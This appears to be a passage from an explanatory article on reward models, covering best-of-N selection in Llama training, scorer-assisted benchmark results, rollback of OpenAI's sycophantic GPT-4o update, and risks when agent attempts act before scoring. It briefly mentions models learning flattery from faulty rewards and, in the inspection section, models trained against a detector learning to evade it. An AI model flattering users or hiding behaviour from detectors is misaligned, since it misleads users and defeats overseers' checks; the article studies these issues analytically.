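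In each round, Meta fine-tuned its 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on whichever of several answers to each prompt the reward model scored highest. It used no other RLHF method until the fourth of five versions, after which it also applied PPO to the fine-tuned model. The smaller Llama 2 models were trained on the answers selected from the 70-billion-parameter model, so one scoring error could affect every model in the family.

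For PPO, the team used the safety reward model's score if the prompt had been tagged as risky or if that score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness reward model's score otherwise. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers below that threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of all unsafe answers. A filter that applied the same scorer and threshold at delivery would have let through the other 45%. In training, the model could still learn general caution from the cases the rule caught.

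The *Llama 2* team watched for overoptimization by comparing its reward models with another trained on more varied public data. It saw no divergence and suggested that regular updates had helped. Annotators supplied new comparisons every week, including comparisons of the latest model's answers before each new round of tuning. Still, Llama 2's lead over ChatGPT was smaller when GPT-4 judged the answers separately than when Meta's own reward models did.

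After RLHF, the team also had to sample at an unusually high temperature, 1.2 to 1.3, to get the highest scores from pools of 10 to 100 answers. This fits the evidence that training narrows the range of a model's answers, because a model with less varied answers needs more randomness to fill a pool with different ones.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a pipeline that used the reward model to choose training examples, not to supply the reward for reinforcement learning. In each of six rounds, the team fine-tuned the model on the answer the reward model scored highest among 10 to 30 for each prompt, then applied direct preference optimization to human comparisons. The team also tried PPO, but found that direct preference optimization needed less computation for large models and performed better, especially at following instructions.

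The Llama 3 team also used the reward model to filter training data. They kept an example if its reward-model score was in the top quarter or if a Llama model gave it full marks. The two ratings often disagreed, and accepting examples that met either standard found more of the good ones. But this filter also admits examples that only one of the two models has overrated. For tool use, such as running code or searching the web, the team dropped reward-model selection because it did not improve results on their benchmarks.

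The Llama 3 team could read the selected answers before the model learned from them. In early rounds, the team found too many emojis, exclamation marks and apologies in the data, and wrote rules to remove or rebalance them. Developers can also log answers during a PPO run, but the weights have usually changed by the time anyone reads them, because PPO reinforces answers as the model generates them.

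### Scoring models at inference

Developers also report benchmark results in which a scoring model picks among several attempts. Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84.8% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, using the equivalent compute of 256 independent samples and a learned scoring model. The scoring model kept improving results after majority voting, which picks the most common answer, had stopped helping.

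For coding, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* describes a procedure with three steps:

1. The model makes several attempts at a software problem in parallel.
2. The system discards any attempt that breaks the tests already visible in the project.
3. An internal scoring model picks the best of the remaining attempts.

Anthropic used the same procedure for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table compares selection with a single attempt. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems, and AIME is a mathematics competition.

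| Model | Benchmark | One attempt | With selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | AIME 2024 | 74% | 93% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | AIME 2024 | 61.3% | 80.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | SWE-bench Verified (489 problems) | 63.7% | 70.3% |
| Claude Opus 4 | SWE-bench Verified | 72.5% | 79.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | SWE-bench Verified | 72.7% | 80.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SWE-bench Verified | 77.2% | 82.0% |

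The o1 figures come from mlx.void.app's *Reasoning & test-time compute*, which gives N as 1,000 and also reports 83% for a consensus of 64 answers. The ten-point difference between consensus and reranking can't all be credited to the scorer, because the reranked pool was about sixteen times as large.

Towards AI reports Claude 3.7 Sonnet's AIME results and a single-attempt coding score of 62.3%. *Claude 3.5/3.7 Sonnet*, a set of notes on the two models, gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet's coding results. Comparing 62.3% with 70.3% would overstate the gain, since the 70.3% score covers only a subset of the problems.

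Anthropic's methodology notes for Claude 4 and Sonnet 4.5 don't give the number of attempts per problem (N) or separate the effect of the tests from the effect of the scoring model. If half the attempts broke existing tests, discarding those would raise the success rate even if the system then chose at random from the rest. The gains of 4.8 to 7.5 percentage points therefore reflect the whole procedure, not just the scoring model. For Sonnet 4.5, the gain was 24 more problems solved out of 500.

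### Benchmark settings and ordinary service

Most users of these models did not receive the kind of responses scored in the right-hand column. Anthropic stated that the newly released Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not offer parallel sampling with selection. Interconnects' *Claude 4 and Anthropic's bet on code* argued that it was misleading for the Claude 4 announcement to report scores from a version that users couldn't access.

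Cost helps explain this gap. In the GPQA test, each attempt could use up to 64,000 tokens of reasoning. At Anthropic's list price of $15 per million output tokens for its Sonnet models, one attempt at that limit would cost a customer $0.96, and 256 would cost about $246. These are upper limits, and the model often stops before using its full budget.

Augment Code's *#1 open-source agent on SWE-Bench Verified by combining Claude 3.7 and O1* describes how the company reached a high benchmark score by using o1 to choose among several attempts. The company decided not to develop this approach further because the added cost was unrealistic for everyday use. It turned instead to fine-tuning its own models with reinforcement learning to make them faster and cheaper. The added cost is easier to justify in the expensive "Pro" subscriptions where Lambert finds such techniques common.

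Results from 2026 often compare one agent with several. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, Anthropic reports 83.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 as a single agent and 86.6% with multiple agents. R&D World (2026) lists a rise from 84.3% to 88.5% for Opus 4.8 and from 88.0% to 93.3% for Mythos 5. Several agents can split up a search or check each other's findings, so a multi-agent score is not evidence of best-of-N selection. Benchmark tables also don't show whether a scoring model chooses the answers that ordinary subscribers get from these newer models.

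### Repairing a scorer and repairing a model

Problems caused by a faulty reward model are not always quicker to fix at inference than in training. OpenAI restored acceptable behaviour in GPT-4o within about two days of recognizing the problem by returning to an earlier version, without any retraining. A company that used a faulty scorer at inference would also have to test the replacement and release it gradually to avoid disrupting the service. Both repairs can be fast when the developer has a good earlier version.

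The difference is larger when the developer wants to keep the rest of an update. Suppose the system in the invented example had used the combined score to select from four answers instead of to train the model. With the primary signal alone, users would receive an answer that agreed with them 6% of the time, because all four candidates would have to agree with them. With the votes added at half weight, that rate would rise to 94%, an even sharper response to the bad signal than training produced. But setting the weight of the votes back to zero would return the rate to 6% on the next request, and the model would keep its newer knowledge.

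A reward model's mistakes can outlast it when the answers it selected are reused as training data. Up to the third version, the Llama 2 team fine-tuned each model only on answers from the previous round. The third version became worse at writing rhymes, so the team began to include the best answers from all earlier rounds, and *Llama 2* reports that this solved the problem. The change also meant that answers chosen by an early reward model could still influence the final weights after a better one had replaced it. A developer who finds a fault in an old reward model may therefore have to rescore the stored answers as well as change the model that selects new ones.

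Rollback also depends on who controls the weights. OpenAI runs ChatGPT on its own servers and could replace the model for everyone. Meta lets people download Llama, so it can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it.

### Inspecting what went wrong

A system that selects answers at inference can store every candidate and its score. If a user complains about flattery, the developer can look up the request to see whether the scorer ranked an honest answer too low or the starting model failed to produce one. The developer can also run a new scorer on the stored candidates to see which past answers it would have changed, without regenerating anything. This requires keeping every candidate, including answers to private questions, for as long as the developer may need them.

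After reinforcement learning, the model produces one answer that can't be traced to a particular reward. Developers can test versions saved before and after training on the same prompts, which shows that behaviour has changed but not which reward signal changed it. Identifying the signal usually requires further training runs with one signal removed. A few days after the rollback, OpenAI had named several changes that may have contributed but was still trying to understand what had gone wrong. Training a model against a detector can also teach it to avoid detection while continuing the behaviour.

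### When a rejected attempt has already acted

A rejected text answer can be deleted without consequences, but an agent, which carries out tasks using software tools, may already have acted by the time its attempt is scored. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* describes a coding agent that can edit files, run commands and push code to GitHub, a site where programmers share projects. If such an agent made four attempts with full access and a scorer selected the third, the agent might already have published code from the other three. This example is inferred from the tool's capabilities, not taken from a reported incident.

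Selecting from several attempts can multiply the risk of harm. If each attempt has a 1% chance of doing something harmful and irreversible, the chance that at least one of 16 does is about 15%, assuming the attempts are independent. Even a perfect scorer wouldn't lower that figure, because scoring happens after the attempts have acted. Attempts that share files can also interfere with one another, so the selected result may contain changes made by a rejected attempt.

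Developers can avoid most of this by giving each attempt its own isolated copy of the project and applying only the selected changes to the real one. The coding benchmarks suit this approach because each attempt ends in a patch, a set of changes that the system can discard. The simulated robot described earlier instead scored its plans in a physics simulator before it moved. Neither approach works well for tasks such as negotiating by email, where the agent has to act to find out what happens next.

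Undoing actions is less reliable. With Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic added checkpoints to Claude Code, which save the user's progress and let them return to an earlier state. Restoring a user's files can repair a bad edit, but it can't unsend a message or take back code that other people have already seen.

An agent trained with a reward model and released to make a single attempt avoids the extra attempts that selection at inference requires, though its one attempt can still cause harm. Reinforcement learning also requires many attempts, but they happen before release, in an environment the developer chooses and can isolate.

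### What developers do not disclose

OpenAI's accounts of the GPT-4o update don't give the weights of its reward signals, the number of votes the company used, or any measured rate of sycophancy before and after the update. They also don't specify whether the company trained a reward model on the votes or used them otherwise. Without this information, outside researchers can't repeat the training or check OpenAI's explanation.

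Anthropic's descriptions of its scoring models leave out how it trained them and how often the models choose a wrong attempt when a correct one is available. Meta's papers are the most detailed, but even *Llama 2* gives no figures for the change that restored the model's rhyming. Lambert notes more broadly that published work on fine-tuning with selected answers seldom documents how developers choose the prompts and the reward model, or where this step belongs in the order of training.

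Users can't easily tell whether a reward model selected the answer they received. If an answer starts to appear at once, the system probably hasn't generated several complete answers and compared them. A long pause is harder to interpret, because a model that reasons before replying also causes one.
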